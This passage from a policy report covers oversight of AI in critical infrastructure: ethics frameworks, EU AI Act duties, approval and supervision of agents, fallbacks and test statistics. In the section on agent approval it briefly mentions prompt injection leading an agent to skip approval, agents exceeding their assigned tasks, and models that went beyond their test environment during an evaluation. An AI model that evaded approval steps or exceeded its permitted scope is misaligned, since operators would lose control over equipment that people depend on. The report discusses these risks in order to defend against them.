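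Five frameworks ask for at least one of these activities. Four appear earlier in this report, and the fifth is *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2025) from Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator. Ofgem has since published a second edition, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector (version 2)* (2026).

| Framework | Principles | Assessment before use | Authority to refuse or stop |
|---|---|---|---|
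| Canadian guide | Safety, security, accountability, transparency, explainability, privacy | Suggests an AI impact assessment for any deployment | An "approving authority" inside the operator, concerned with security and safety |
| DHS framework | Rights, privacy, non-discrimination | Developers test for bias; civil society studies effects on communities | Executives take part in key decisions |
| Ofgem's guidance | Safety, security, fairness, environmental sustainability | Risk assessment that covers fair treatment of consumers | Board oversight and independent challenge |
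| Radanliev and colleagues | Two published sets of AI ethics principles | Data protection assessment and a map of ethical risks | Nobody named |
| Article 27 of the EU AI Act | Fundamental rights | Compulsory for some deployers, with an exemption for critical infrastructure | Deployers notify an authority but do not need its approval |

### Guidance from Canada, the United States and Great Britain

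The Canadian Forum for Digital Infrastructure Resilience recommends in its guide that the impact assessment cover purchased systems as well as those an operator builds. It explains only that organisations need to understand the impact of AI "in the overall system", so an operator could complete the assessment without considering customers. Of the frameworks, the guide comes closest to naming someone who must approve a system, because the designer has to show the operator's approving authority that the system is functional and sufficiently secure and safe. The guide recommends fairness only to developers and leaves it out of the trust considerations that operators should document.

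In the DHS framework, most duties to communities fall on organisations other than private operators. Developers should test their models for bias, according to Morrison Foerster. Government bodies, which have the broadest duty, should ensure that companies are "appropriately protecting the rights of individuals and communities", according to the framework text quoted in Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. These bodies should also avoid discriminatory uses of AI and refuse to fund discriminatory technologies. Universities, consumer advocates and other civil society groups help to measure AI's effects on communities, according to Security Today's *DHS Releases Framework for Safe, Secure Deployment of AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2024).

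The law firm Alston & Bird highlights recommendations that operators involve humans in consequential decisions, be open with the public and give executives a role. Security Today adds that operators should monitor how their AI systems perform and share the results with developers and researchers. That would help, but it happens after deployment. A developer can test whether a model responds differently to different dialects but cannot know that the residents of one district rarely report faults, so someone at the operator has to look for that.

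Ofgem is the most explicit about fairness. It warns that AI can discriminate against people directly or indirectly, and it expects companies to test for this, train staff to notice unfair treatment and offer redress. The 2025 edition of its guidance called for "robust independent challenge" and clear senior oversight. The 2026 edition adds that companies should record the basis for AI decisions and let users escalate any that look incorrect, biased or opaque.

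Ofgem's AI guidance for the energy sector weakened one of the UK government's five AI principles, contestability. This principle means that people should be able to contest a harmful AI decision. In *AI in the energy sector guidance consultation*, Ofgem explained that some of the five principles were outcomes and others were means to them. It reduced the list to four outcomes, and contestability is no longer a heading. Ofgem instead asks for "any necessary redress", and companies are the first to judge what is necessary. In an appendix to the 2026 edition, Ofgem partly restores the principle by asking companies to enable affected people to understand and challenge AI outputs.

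The guidance is voluntary, but Ofgem ties it to binding duties. Energy licences already require companies to treat customers fairly, and Ofgem can fine a company up to 10% of its turnover for breaching its licence, even if an AI system caused the breach. The guidance's weak point is the word "proportionate", which qualifies most of the advice. Ofgem defends this flexibility by arguing that detailed rules would have to anticipate every eventuality in a fast-moving technology. Until something goes wrong, however, the flexibility also leaves a company free to decide that a thin review is proportionate.

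The cyber agencies' documents offer much less on ethical review. None of the four principles in the December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners mentions fairness or rights. The nearest points in *Joint Guidance*, a summary by NCSC New Zealand, one of those partners, are to "consider regulatory compliance" and "maintain transparency". The May 2026 guidance on agents treats accountability as a risk, but it focuses on tracing which agent caused an outcome, which a company can do without answering to the people it harmed. This is a reasonable division of labour for security agencies, but an operator who reads only their guidance may never be prompted to ask which customers are harmed by an AI system's mistakes.

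### The framework by Radanliev, Santos and Ani

The academic framework covers ethics alongside security and staff acceptance. Radanliev and colleagues divide its contents into three tiers:

- **Adoption and acceptance** draws on theories of why people take up new technology, including the Technology Acceptance Model, which emphasises how useful and how easy to use people find a tool.
- **Security and resilience** rests on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and on NIST's general cybersecurity framework.
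- **Ethics and regulation** combines the Asilomar AI Principles, the engineering body IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design* and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

Each tier has tasks at each of five lifecycle stages.

| Stage | Adoption | Security | Ethics and regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Design | Define users' needs; map stakeholders; anticipate resistance | Identify points of attack; write secure code | Assess data protection impact; map ethical risks |
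| 2. Implementation | Make the system usable and accessible | Train the model on hostile inputs; test in an isolated environment | Build in privacy; review for bias |
| 3. Monitoring | Track use and satisfaction | Attempt break-ins; check robustness | Audit algorithms; look for gaps in explanations; confirm that consent continues |
| 4. Compliance | Fit the system to company policy and culture | Apply NIST's framework; keep logs | Align with privacy law, sector law and AI standards |
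| 5. Feedback | Use comments to retrain the model and improve the interface | Fix known flaws; repeat attack tests | Audit again; reassess fairness and accountability |

An infrastructure company would quickly run into two problems with the framework. The adoption tier mostly concerns users, and the users of a control-room assistant are staff. Customers who lose their water because of its advice never use it, so the operator has to remember to include them when it maps stakeholders. The framework also gives no one the power to halt a project. Even if an audit at stage 3 found serious bias, the next step would still be compliance paperwork.

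For the literature review behind the framework, Radanliev and colleagues searched four academic databases for work from January 2019 to September 2024 and found 1,526 records. After removing 311 duplicates, they screened the titles and abstracts of the remaining 1,215, read 439 papers in full and judged 147 eligible. The final set contained 112 peer-reviewed articles and 12 white papers. They coded these papers into four themes (ethical governance, resistance to attack, privacy and regulation) and built the tiers from the themes and the existing theories.

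The literature search combined terms for generative AI with terms such as "security", "ethics" and "resilience". It included no term for infrastructure, energy, water or industrial control, although the article presents the framework as a pathway for national critical infrastructure. The article also announces expert interviews and regression analysis but reports no results from either. It reports no trial of the framework on any deployment and leaves validation in specific sectors to future research. The framework is best read as a checklist of ideas from the general literature, and there is no evidence yet that using it changes outcomes.

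### Auditing, explanation, consent and differential privacy

Radanliev and colleagues propose four tools for the ethics tier, all established techniques, but do not describe how an operator would use them.

An algorithmic audit compares a system's results across groups of people. The auditor picks an outcome, such as hours without power, and checks whether some groups fare worse for no legitimate reason. With an LLM, the auditor can also run paired tests, which change only one detail of the input, such as a district's name. The same prompt can produce different answers, so the auditor needs to run each version many times. The auditor also needs to know who belongs to which group, so a company that avoids collecting sensitive data for privacy reasons may be unable to check for discrimination.

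Explainability-by-design means choosing a system whose reasons people can inspect, instead of trying to reconstruct them later. A points formula with published weights meets this standard, but an LLM does not. Asking an LLM to explain itself produces more generated text, which may not describe how it reached the answer. Ofgem's suggestions for what an explanation might cover include the data behind the model, the factors that most influenced an output and what the system would have decided in other circumstances.

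A consent management system records what each person agreed to, for which purpose and when. Software checks the record before using the data and stops if the person has withdrawn consent. This works well for a database, but withdrawal is hard to apply to a model already trained on the data. Ofgem notes that practical, robust methods for removing data from AI do not currently exist, so a company may have to delete the model, remove the person's records and train again. Consent is also a poor safeguard for services such as electricity, which few households can realistically refuse.

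Differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person from a published result. Take two versions of a dataset that differ only in whether they include a particular person. A procedure is ε-differentially private if, for every set of possible results S,

P(result in S, with the person) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, without the person),

and the same holds with the two versions swapped. The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less the result depends on any individual.

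The usual way to publish a count is to add random noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε. Suppose 12 households in a district depend on medical equipment and ε is 0.5, so the noise has a scale of 2. Adding or removing one household's data then changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most about 1.65. The published figure will usually be within three of the true 12, but about one time in 20 it will be off by more than six. That may be accurate enough for regional planning, but not for deciding whether a village needs a generator tonight. Developers can train models under the same guarantee by limiting each record's influence and adding noise during training, which generally makes the models less accurate.

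### The EU's exemption for critical infrastructure

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires a fundamental rights impact assessment before the first use of certain high-risk systems. It applies to public bodies, to private companies that provide public services, and to companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 27*, the European Commission's online copy of the text, the deployer must describe:

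- how it will use the system, for how long and how often
- which people and groups the system is likely to affect, and the specific risks of harm to them
- how humans will oversee it
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain

The deployer then sends the results to a market surveillance authority and updates the assessment if circumstances change.

The article exempts systems in point 2 of Annex III, the high-risk category for safety components of critical infrastructure. Without this exemption, the duty would probably apply to a power company, because it provides a public service. The German legal site activeMind.legal describes point 2 as the only exception among the Annex III uses. The duty also does not cover AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices, because the article applies only to systems that are high-risk under Annex III.

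Article 27 does not explain the exemption, but there is a decent case for it. Point 2 covers systems such as pressure monitors and fire alarms, which protect whoever is nearby and do not sort people into groups. Assessing a pressure monitor's effect on fundamental rights would probably reveal little and might delay a useful safety device. The other high-risk duties, including risk management and human oversight, still apply from December 2027 and deal more directly with physical harm. If a system processes personal data in risky ways, the GDPR may still require an impact assessment.

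One argument against excluding water and power from the article is that deployers know how a system will be used. As activeMind.legal points out, deployers carry out the assessment because the effects on people's rights depend on the context of use. A provider's risk management cannot replace that assessment. For example, a leak detector might work best where a utility has installed the most sensors. If those areas are the newer suburbs, residents of older districts get less protection from the same product. A failure of water or power can also kill people, so the stakes are higher than in some uses the article does cover.

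The exemption makes sense for a device that raises the same alarm for everyone, but it is much harder to justify for a system that influences who receives a service first or who gets better protection. A narrower exemption could have covered the alarms and still required ethical review for systems that influence these decisions.

### Ranking districts after a power cut

Suppose an electricity network company wants an LLM to help rank districts for reconnection after storms. The LLM reads customers' messages, call transcripts and engineers' notes, then drafts a ranking with reasons. A control-room supervisor approves or changes it.

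One night, two districts are without power and one repair crew is free. Eastgate has 4,000 homes and needs a two-hour repair. Millbrook has 900 homes and needs a three-hour repair. Millbrook also has a care home where residents use breathing equipment, and its backup battery will last four hours.

If the crew starts in Eastgate, Eastgate's homes are without power for two more hours and Millbrook's for five, a total of 12,500 home-hours. If it starts in Millbrook, the total is 22,700. A rule that minimises home-hours therefore picks Eastgate and leaves the care home without power for an hour. It may be best to repair Eastgate first and send a portable generator to Millbrook, but somebody would have to know about the battery to choose this.

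The LLM could help here, because the battery might be mentioned only in an engineer's note that a formula would not use. It could also make things worse by treating the volume of complaints as a sign of need, for example if 600 people in Eastgate have sent messages and 20 in Millbrook have. Ofgem warns that digitally excluded customers may be poorly represented in the data that AI systems use, and a district with many elderly residents could send few messages because those residents are digitally excluded.

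A review has to take place well before the storm. It would ask at least the following.

| Question | Data needed | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| What should the ranking achieve? | Homes without power, repair times, sites where an outage threatens life | Executives, after consulting customer groups |
| Does the company need an LLM? | Past storms, ranked by a simple formula and by the LLM | The project's manager |
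| Who is missing from the data? | Messages per household in each district; gaps in the register of vulnerable customers | The customer service team, with councils and charities |
| Does the ranking disadvantage any group without good reason? | Past restoration times, compared with age, disability and income by district | An auditor who did not build the system |
| How can people challenge a ranking? | Inputs, drafts, reasons and the supervisor's changes | The complaints team |
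| When must staff stop using it? | Missed critical sites; disagreement between repeated runs | A named manager with the power to switch it off |

The first question is the hardest because it has no technical answer. Ranking by number of homes is quick and easy to defend in public. Giving priority to medical need protects the people most at risk, but it leaves more homes without power for longer and is likely to cause disputes over who qualifies. Executives should decide the rule in advance and publish it. Otherwise, the LLM's outputs will in effect set the rule, which may change from night to night.

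A sensible review would probably give the LLM a smaller role. The LLM could extract facts from the messages and notes, linking each to its source, and a published formula could produce the ranking. Staff could then check by phone whether the battery really lasts four hours, instead of judging a paragraph of plausible reasoning. The auditor could test the LLM's part by swapping the two districts' names in old storm records.

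British energy companies keep registers of vulnerable customers so they can give them extra help, but some people who need that help will never have signed up. The entries can also reveal health conditions, so the company should keep them away from an externally hosted model. Its own software can look up exact addresses and add the numbers to the formula. Differential privacy would be unsuitable for this step because the noise it adds could hide the care home.

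The requirements depend on where the company operates. In Great Britain, Ofgem holds that a company cannot outsource accountability for fairness or safety, so it would still answer to the regulator if the LLM's supplier were at fault, although the contract might let it recover some of the cost. In the United States, under the DHS framework, a private company should be open about its use of AI and involve people in consequential decisions. A city-owned utility would also be subject to the advice against discriminatory uses, because Morrison Foerster counts government-controlled entities as part of the public sector.

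In the EU, the company would first have to classify the tool. It might count as a safety component, because a ranking that overlooks a care home could endanger its residents. The tool would then be a high-risk system under point 2, but Article 27 would exempt it from the rights assessment. If it is not a safety component, it is not high-risk under point 2. In either case, the company would need a rights assessment only if the tool also belonged to another high-risk category. The GDPR would probably still require an assessment because the tool uses health data.

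Within the company, people should be held responsible for the decisions they made. Executives answer for the priority rule, and the manager who approved the tool answers for its testing. The supervisor who signs off a ranking can fairly be held responsible for ignoring a clear warning about a battery, but not for missing a warning that the LLM left out of its draft and that nobody gave the supervisor time to find.

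## Human oversight and fallback the frameworks require

Most of the frameworks call for human oversight, but its value depends on details such as what the overseer can see, how long they have and what they are allowed to do about a problem. The supervisor in the storm example could change the LLM's ranking but might not have had time to find what the draft left out.

### Approval, supervision and review

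A person can approve an AI system's action before it happens, supervise the system and interrupt it if needed, or review its actions afterwards. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) call approval a "gate", because the action cannot go ahead without the person's consent, and supervision a "switch", because the action goes ahead unless the person stops it.

A system that gives staff 60 seconds to veto a command is a form of supervision, even if its screen looks like an approval screen. If the only person on the night shift is on the phone, the command runs when the 60 seconds are up, whereas an approval system would wait for a response.

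Reviewing an action afterward can't change it, but it can lead staff to adjust or retrain the system. Baum and Laux also describe oversight through limits that people set in advance and can revise. For example, nobody can intervene during a car's emergency stop, but a person can adjust how sensitive the braking is.

| Form of oversight | What the person must know | Time they need | Authority they must have |
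|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | The state of the equipment, what the action will do and how it could go wrong | Enough to check the facts while the action waits | To refuse or ask for more information, without a penalty for the delay |
| Supervision | What normal operation looks like and which departures are dangerous | Enough to notice, decide and act before the harm is done | To interrupt immediately, without asking a manager |
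| Review | What the AI did, what information it had and what happened next | Regular working hours set aside for the job | To change settings, withdraw permissions or suspend the system |

The physical process determines how long a person has to correct an AI system's error. For example, an AI system might set a pump so fast that a tank will overflow in 20 minutes. An alarm sounds after 8 minutes, the person on duty needs 5 to find the cause, and the pump needs 2 to slow down, which leaves 5 minutes to spare. If the error were a chemical overdose that reached customers in 10 minutes, the same 15-minute response would come 5 minutes too late. The operator would then need a person to approve the dose beforehand or a conventional device to limit it.

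Knowledge, time and authority are not enough if the overseer is exhausted or indifferent. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for effective oversight, which *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) summarises as the means to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise risks, control over one's own conduct, and the motivation to do the job properly. A long run of routine requests makes the last two harder to maintain. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval as the strongest and slowest form of control, but warns that it turns into rubber-stamping when there is too much to approve. The experiments on reviewers discussed later give a better idea of how serious this problem is.

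In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the power to do it. They judge oversight by whether it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, a complete set of signatures is not enough, because it shows only that staff followed the procedure.

### Limits on AI that controls equipment

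CISA and its partners advise against using LLMs to "make safety decisions" in OT because of concerns about reliability. They list unsafe operating conditions and equipment damage among the possible results of giving staff false information.

The word "make" is somewhat ambiguous. If an LLM's output indicates that a tank is safe to enter, the technician formally makes the decision, but may have no other information to base it on. A cautious operator would read the advice as also ruling out an LLM as the only source of information for a safety decision.

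The agencies also advise operators to limit AI's active control of OT without a human in the loop. This covers predictive models as well as LLMs, and "limit" is weaker than "prohibit". The advice depends on what the system does:

- If the AI only makes recommendations, staff can put them through the plant's existing process for approving changes.
- If it influences control directly, the agencies urge caution because a problem can escalate before staff notice it.
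- If it updates the control logic, the operator should create points where a person has to step in. A safety threshold, a reading from another sensor or a change in the equipment's state could trigger them.

The nuclear regulators of Canada (CNSC), the United Kingdom (ONR) and the United States (NRC) examine the time problem more closely in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The paper is explicitly neither a requirement nor guidance. It sorts AI systems by how serious a failure would be and how autonomously they work.

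Where failure could be serious, the safeguards needed depend largely on whether people can verify the AI's output before anyone acts on it. They usually can when AI helps plan maintenance of a safety system, although they need a robust way of checking. They may not have time when AI optimises a reactor's controls. In that case, either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to compensate if it fails. The regulators also state that no method exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. This makes relying on the AI alone very hard to justify, so in practice the operator needs the more robust system.

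An AI system's immediate effects can be a poor guide to its risk. The regulators describe a system that recommends less maintenance on a nuclear plant's turbine. Reducing maintenance could cause more unexpected turbine shutdowns, which shut down the reactor and place unnecessary demands on its protection systems. A person who approved each reduction separately might find nothing wrong with any of them.

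### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 will make human oversight a legal duty for high-risk infrastructure systems from December 2027. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, its online copy of the amended text, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Providers can build in the oversight measures, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The people assigned to oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

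- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence shows that it is wrong
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

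Article 14 does not generally require approval of each action. It requires two people to confirm a result separately only for certain biometric identification systems, with exceptions. Baum and Laux interpret the legal duty as a demanding kind of supervision, in which the person must be prepared and able to intervene. The requirement on automation bias looks weaker, because people can be aware of a bias and still act on it.

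Many tools that advise control-room staff will be exempt from Article 14 because they are not high-risk. In its draft examples, the European Commission excludes an AI system that warns a grid control centre about impending outages so that staff can switch loads. The Commission reasons that the system is only one precaution among several and that a false warning does not cause an outage. It does not discuss missed warnings, but CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely too heavily on AI may miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it. Operators of such tools would do well to use Article 14's list anyway.

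### When an agent needs approval

ASD's ACSC and its partners want system designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when an agent needs human approval. An agent that made this decision could misjudge an action as harmless, or an attacker could use prompt injection to make it skip approval.

The agencies want a person to approve any high-impact action in advance, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records. A request to delete logs should wait in quarantine until a person has reviewed it. The agencies also advise operators to test regularly whether an agent can get around its approval steps.

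Operators should sort actions by potential impact, likelihood of error and reversibility to decide where the checkpoints belong. Engineers can usually judge impact and reversibility from their knowledge of the equipment, but the likelihood of an LLM error is much harder to estimate, especially for actions the LLM rarely takes. It therefore seems wise to use likelihood mainly to tighten oversight. A low estimate shouldn't exempt a dangerous, irreversible action from approval.

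These rules can be reconciled with the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks, even though an agent confined to such tasks should have no reason to reset a controller. The agencies also warn that an agent approved for low-risk work must not be able to move into riskier activities on its own. The checkpoints can therefore be read as a barrier in case an agent exceeds its job, rather than as permission to assign resets to agents.

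Operators should also widen an agent's autonomy in stages. They start with restricted access and evaluate the agent continuously, then expand its role or, after failures, withdraw permissions. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated this advice after OpenAI models went beyond their test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation. It wants autonomy to increase "only as confidence and assurance measures mature".

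Neither document specifies how much successful work justifies the next stage. An operator has to set that standard itself, preferably before anyone becomes attached to the agent. It should also move the agent back a stage when the supplier replaces the underlying model, because the record of good performance was achieved with the old model.

### Six actions of a maintenance agent

The water utility's assistant could search manuals and draft work orders. A more capable maintenance agent might also read fault logs, change inspection dates and send commands to equipment. The table sorts six possible actions. The likelihoods are rough estimates of the kind a utility might make after a trial.

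| Action | Impact of an error | Likelihood of an error | Reversibility | Oversight | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a pump controller's fault log | Low | Low | Nothing to reverse | Review: a technician checks a sample each week | A technician reads the log directly |
| Draft a work order | Low until a crew uses it | Moderate | Easy before issue | Approval: a planner checks the draft before issuing it | Standard template and the equipment manual |
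| Postpone a routine inspection by up to a week | Moderate | Moderate | Easy until the pump fails | Supervision: a planner has two days to cancel the change | Fixed inspection calendar |
| Test a pump that is out of service | Moderate | Low | Damage may be permanent | Supervision: a technician beside the pump can stop the test | The technician runs the test from a checklist |
| Raise the vibration level that triggers an alarm | High | Moderate | Easy, if someone notices | Approval: an engineer takes a separate vibration reading first | The old setting, and a fixed cut-out that the agent cannot change |
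| Reset the controller of a running pump | High | Unknown; too few cases | The interruption cannot be undone | Approval: control-room staff decide and a technician carries out the reset | Standby pump under manual control; a spare controller with a saved configuration |

Anyone with access can restore the old alarm setting in seconds, but a wrong value may cause no visible trouble until a bearing fails without warning. The engineer therefore has to check each new value before it takes effect, even though the change is easy to reverse.

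The person approving the reset needs to know what the pump is supplying, what the valves will do during a restart, whether the standby pump works and whether the saved configuration is current. They may need 15 minutes to find out. They must also be free to refuse, even if the maintenance manager wants the fault cleared before the shift ends. If nobody is available, the reset waits and the standby pump takes over. The agent only proposes the reset, so its own role stays within the May 2026 advice to use agents for low-risk tasks.

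Inspection postponements also need a limit set in advance, because the agent could otherwise postpone the same inspection every week, and each change would look minor to the planner. The utility could allow one postponement per pump and none beyond the manufacturer's maximum interval.

Even with that limit, two reasonable actions can combine badly. For example, a planner might accept a later inspection of a pump while an engineer accepts a higher alarm level on the same pump, and neither knows about the other's decision. So the utility also needs to periodically review everything the agent has done to each piece of equipment.

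### Fallback and manual skills

A fallback is a tested way to return to conventional automation or manual control when the AI fails. CISA and its partners advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety standards. Operators should also record a known good state they can restore, and update their functional safety procedures to cover the new ways the AI can fail.

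For an AI system that adjusts pump speeds, a fallback could work as follows:

1. Conventional software compares each proposed speed with a fixed safe range, and the resulting water pressure with an independent sensor.
2. If either value is outside its limits, the software ignores the AI and returns control to the ordinary pump controller.
3. An alarm tells staff that this has happened and shows the readings that caused it.
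4. If the ordinary controller also fails, staff operate the pump by hand.
5. An engineer finds the cause and decides when the AI may resume.

The first step of a fallback should not depend on the AI, because a faulty model may not detect its own fault. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC similarly argue for limiting AI inputs and outputs with conventional systems. If every output that the limits allow is safe, the operator can rely on the limits instead of the AI. The regulators also ask how control returns to the AI after a person has intervened. An AI system that resumes with hour-old data about the plant could repeat the original mistake.

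Stopping the AI and stopping the equipment can have different effects. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that agents stop by default in uncertain situations and refer the problem to a person. This works well for an agent that drafts work orders. But if an AI system stops adjusting a pump, the last speed it chose may be wrong an hour later, and switching off the pump may leave people without water. In such cases, the conventional controller has to take over.

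The AI may also become unavailable because of problems outside the operator's own systems. In May 2026 CISA launched CI Fortify, a planning initiative for attacks in which operators can trust neither their internet connection nor their suppliers. Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational* reports that operators should prepare to run their OT in isolation for weeks or months, and rehearse replacing components or changing to manual operation. A cloud-based maintenance agent would be unavailable from the first day of isolation, so staff would need local copies of the manuals and the ability to work without the agent.

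That ability can fade if the AI does the routine work, because staff practise less and take over mainly after something has gone wrong. CISA and its partners recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as voltage readings, temperature sensors or their own senses, and to know what to do when an output is invalid. The nuclear regulators suggest keeping minimum qualifications for jobs that AI assists, and teaching staff to recognise an AI failure, take control and restore the system.

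Neither document specifies how often staff should practise. A utility could run one pumping station without AI for a shift each month. It would lose some efficiency during that shift but would find out whether the fallback works.

### The loss of speed

Requiring human approval can remove the speed that led an operator to adopt AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* says it is impossible to approve every action when an agent plans and acts over a long task. Supervising the agent instead is also difficult, because the overseer needs a signal that separates bad actions from merely unusual ones.

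The objection is strongest in cyber defence. John Harmon, an executive at the security company Elastic, told MeriTalk that Elastic's research found attackers used stolen credentials an average of eight minutes after the initial infection. He argued that defenders cannot respond to such attacks with "only human-speed processes", though he still wants people to oversee critical decisions. Elastic benefits from demand for automated defence, but waiting for approval does give the intruder more time.

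ASD's ACSC and its partners reply that, until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature, organisations should put resilience, reversibility and containment of risk before efficiency. This is persuasive for maintenance, where a job such as a pump inspection can usually wait until morning. If an agent drafts a work order in one minute instead of an hour, a ten-minute check still leaves most of the time saved.

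In cyber defence, the same priorities can justify some automatic action. Disconnecting an office laptop is easy to reverse and contains an attack, so an operator could approve that response in advance and review each use later. But disconnecting a controller that runs a treatment plant could cause the disruption the operator wants to prevent, so a person should decide whether to do it.

Some actions must happen faster than a person can respond. Industrial plants already handle many of these with conventional automation, such as reactor protection systems that act when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. Engineers can analyse and test such rules in ways they cannot yet analyse and test an LLM, so the need for speed does not necessarily justify using generative AI.

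### Why explanations may not support oversight

It seems natural to explain an AI system's actions to the people who have to approve them. CISA and its partners advise staff to ask for clear documentation of how the AI reached its output, and advise operators to explore models that people can interpret.

The agencies are much less confident about the available explainability tools, which are designed to help developers understand a model. They say it is an open question whether these tools would be adequate for OT.

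Even an accurate explanation may not give an overseer the information they need. An agent might correctly report that it recommended a reset because a sensor showed no flow, but if the sensor is broken, the recommendation is still wrong. Control-room staff at nuclear plants are in a better position with conventional equipment. According to CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, they can memorise its logic circuits and check a suspicious reading against other instruments.

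An explanation can also make the person's judgement less independent. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) argues that effective assessment requires judgement at least partly independent of the system. An engineer who sees only the readings the agent selected and a fluent argument for the reset may check whether the argument is coherent instead of whether the pump has a fault.

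References to sources are more useful because staff can check them. ASD's ACSC and its partners want AI agents to show where the key parts of a response came from. An engineer can then open the cited page of a pump manual and see whether it contains the maintenance step. This check can expose an invented instruction, though it does not prove that the step suits the pump.

*Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) focuses on the decision the person has to make. Among other things, it calls for giving people information that helps them decide whether and how to intervene and understand the likely effects. The paper acknowledges that no empirical studies have yet derived such requirements, so they are design advice with little evidence behind them. A screen for the controller reset that followed this advice would show live readings from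 independent sensors, which equipment will stop during the restart, and how to refuse the reset. The agent's reasons could go underneath.

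## What calculation shows about testing and layered checks

The nuclear regulators know of no method for quantifying an AI component's probability of failure. But even before collecting any field data, an operator can calculate how much testing it would take to support a claimed failure rate and how many errors to expect a reviewer to miss. The results depend on assumptions, several of which don't hold for LLMs and agents.

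### How many failure-free trials a claim needs

Suppose a utility wants to claim that its maintenance assistant gives a dangerous answer in fewer than 1 in 100 uses. Engineers ask it questions and find no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate were p and the trials were independent, the probability of n clean answers in a row would be (1 − p)^n. The engineers choose n so that this probability is only 5%:

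(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p this is about 3/p. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 100 takes about 300 failure-free trials, 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000, and 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) applies the same formula to AI that reads financial documents and finds that a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 error-free cases.

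The 95% means that a system that fails at rate p or higher would pass the test at most one time in 20. It is not the probability that this assistant is good enough, which also depends on what the engineers had reason to believe before the test.

The test can also reject good systems. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure, and one that is ten times better still fails the test about a quarter of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) therefore sets the number of trials by limiting both the risk of accepting a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one. An LLM that gave dangerous answers in 2% of cases would have about a 0.2% chance of completing 300 trials without giving one.

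### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is an international standard on the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), each with a target probability of dangerous failure. For a function that acts only on demand, such as an emergency pump shutdown, the target applies to each demand.

Each level covers a range. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the number of trials needed to get below the top of the range. A table in an annex to the standard gives the number needed to get below the bottom, which is ten times as many. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces that table.

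| Level | Dangerous failures per demand | Clean trials, top of range | Clean trials, bottom of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 30 | 300 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 300 | 3,000 |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |

Ladkin points out that the standard sets these targets for complete safety functions, including hardware, and has no explicit numerical targets for software. An LLM that advises maintenance staff would not normally be a safety function, so the levels are only a point of comparison for it.

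Judging an LLM's answers takes far more work than generating them. If an engineer needs five minutes per answer, judging 3,000 answers takes 250 hours, and judging 30,000 takes more than a working year.

Functions that run continuously have targets for dangerous failures per hour. SIL 1 allows fewer than one in 100,000 hours, which takes about 34 years of failure-free running to support at 95% confidence. SIL 4 takes about 34,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered aircraft software with an allowed failure probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. Observing a single failure would take over a million years, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once. They allow an exception for a system that rarely receives inputs and that testers can run much faster than real time. An assistant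 that staff consult a few times a day is closer to this exception than one that continuously adjusts a pump.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion using a different method. If an observer starts with no knowledge of a system, 1,000 hours without failure give only an even chance of another 1,000. To claim a million failure-free hours after a 1,000-hour test, the observer must already believe most of the claim before the test starts.

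### Why the assumptions fail for AI

The formula is valid only if the trials resemble real use. Ladkin describes software whose developer told assessors that it did not depend on GPS. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly. No number of trials without the jammer would have revealed the dependence. A utility that tests an assistant on past work orders has a similar problem, because the orders will include many routine services and few floods.

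Testers can correct for an unrepresentative sample if they know how it differs from real use. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) does this by weighting the results. Weighting helps when testers deliberately include extra flood cases and know how common floods are, but not when a condition is missing because nobody thought to include it.

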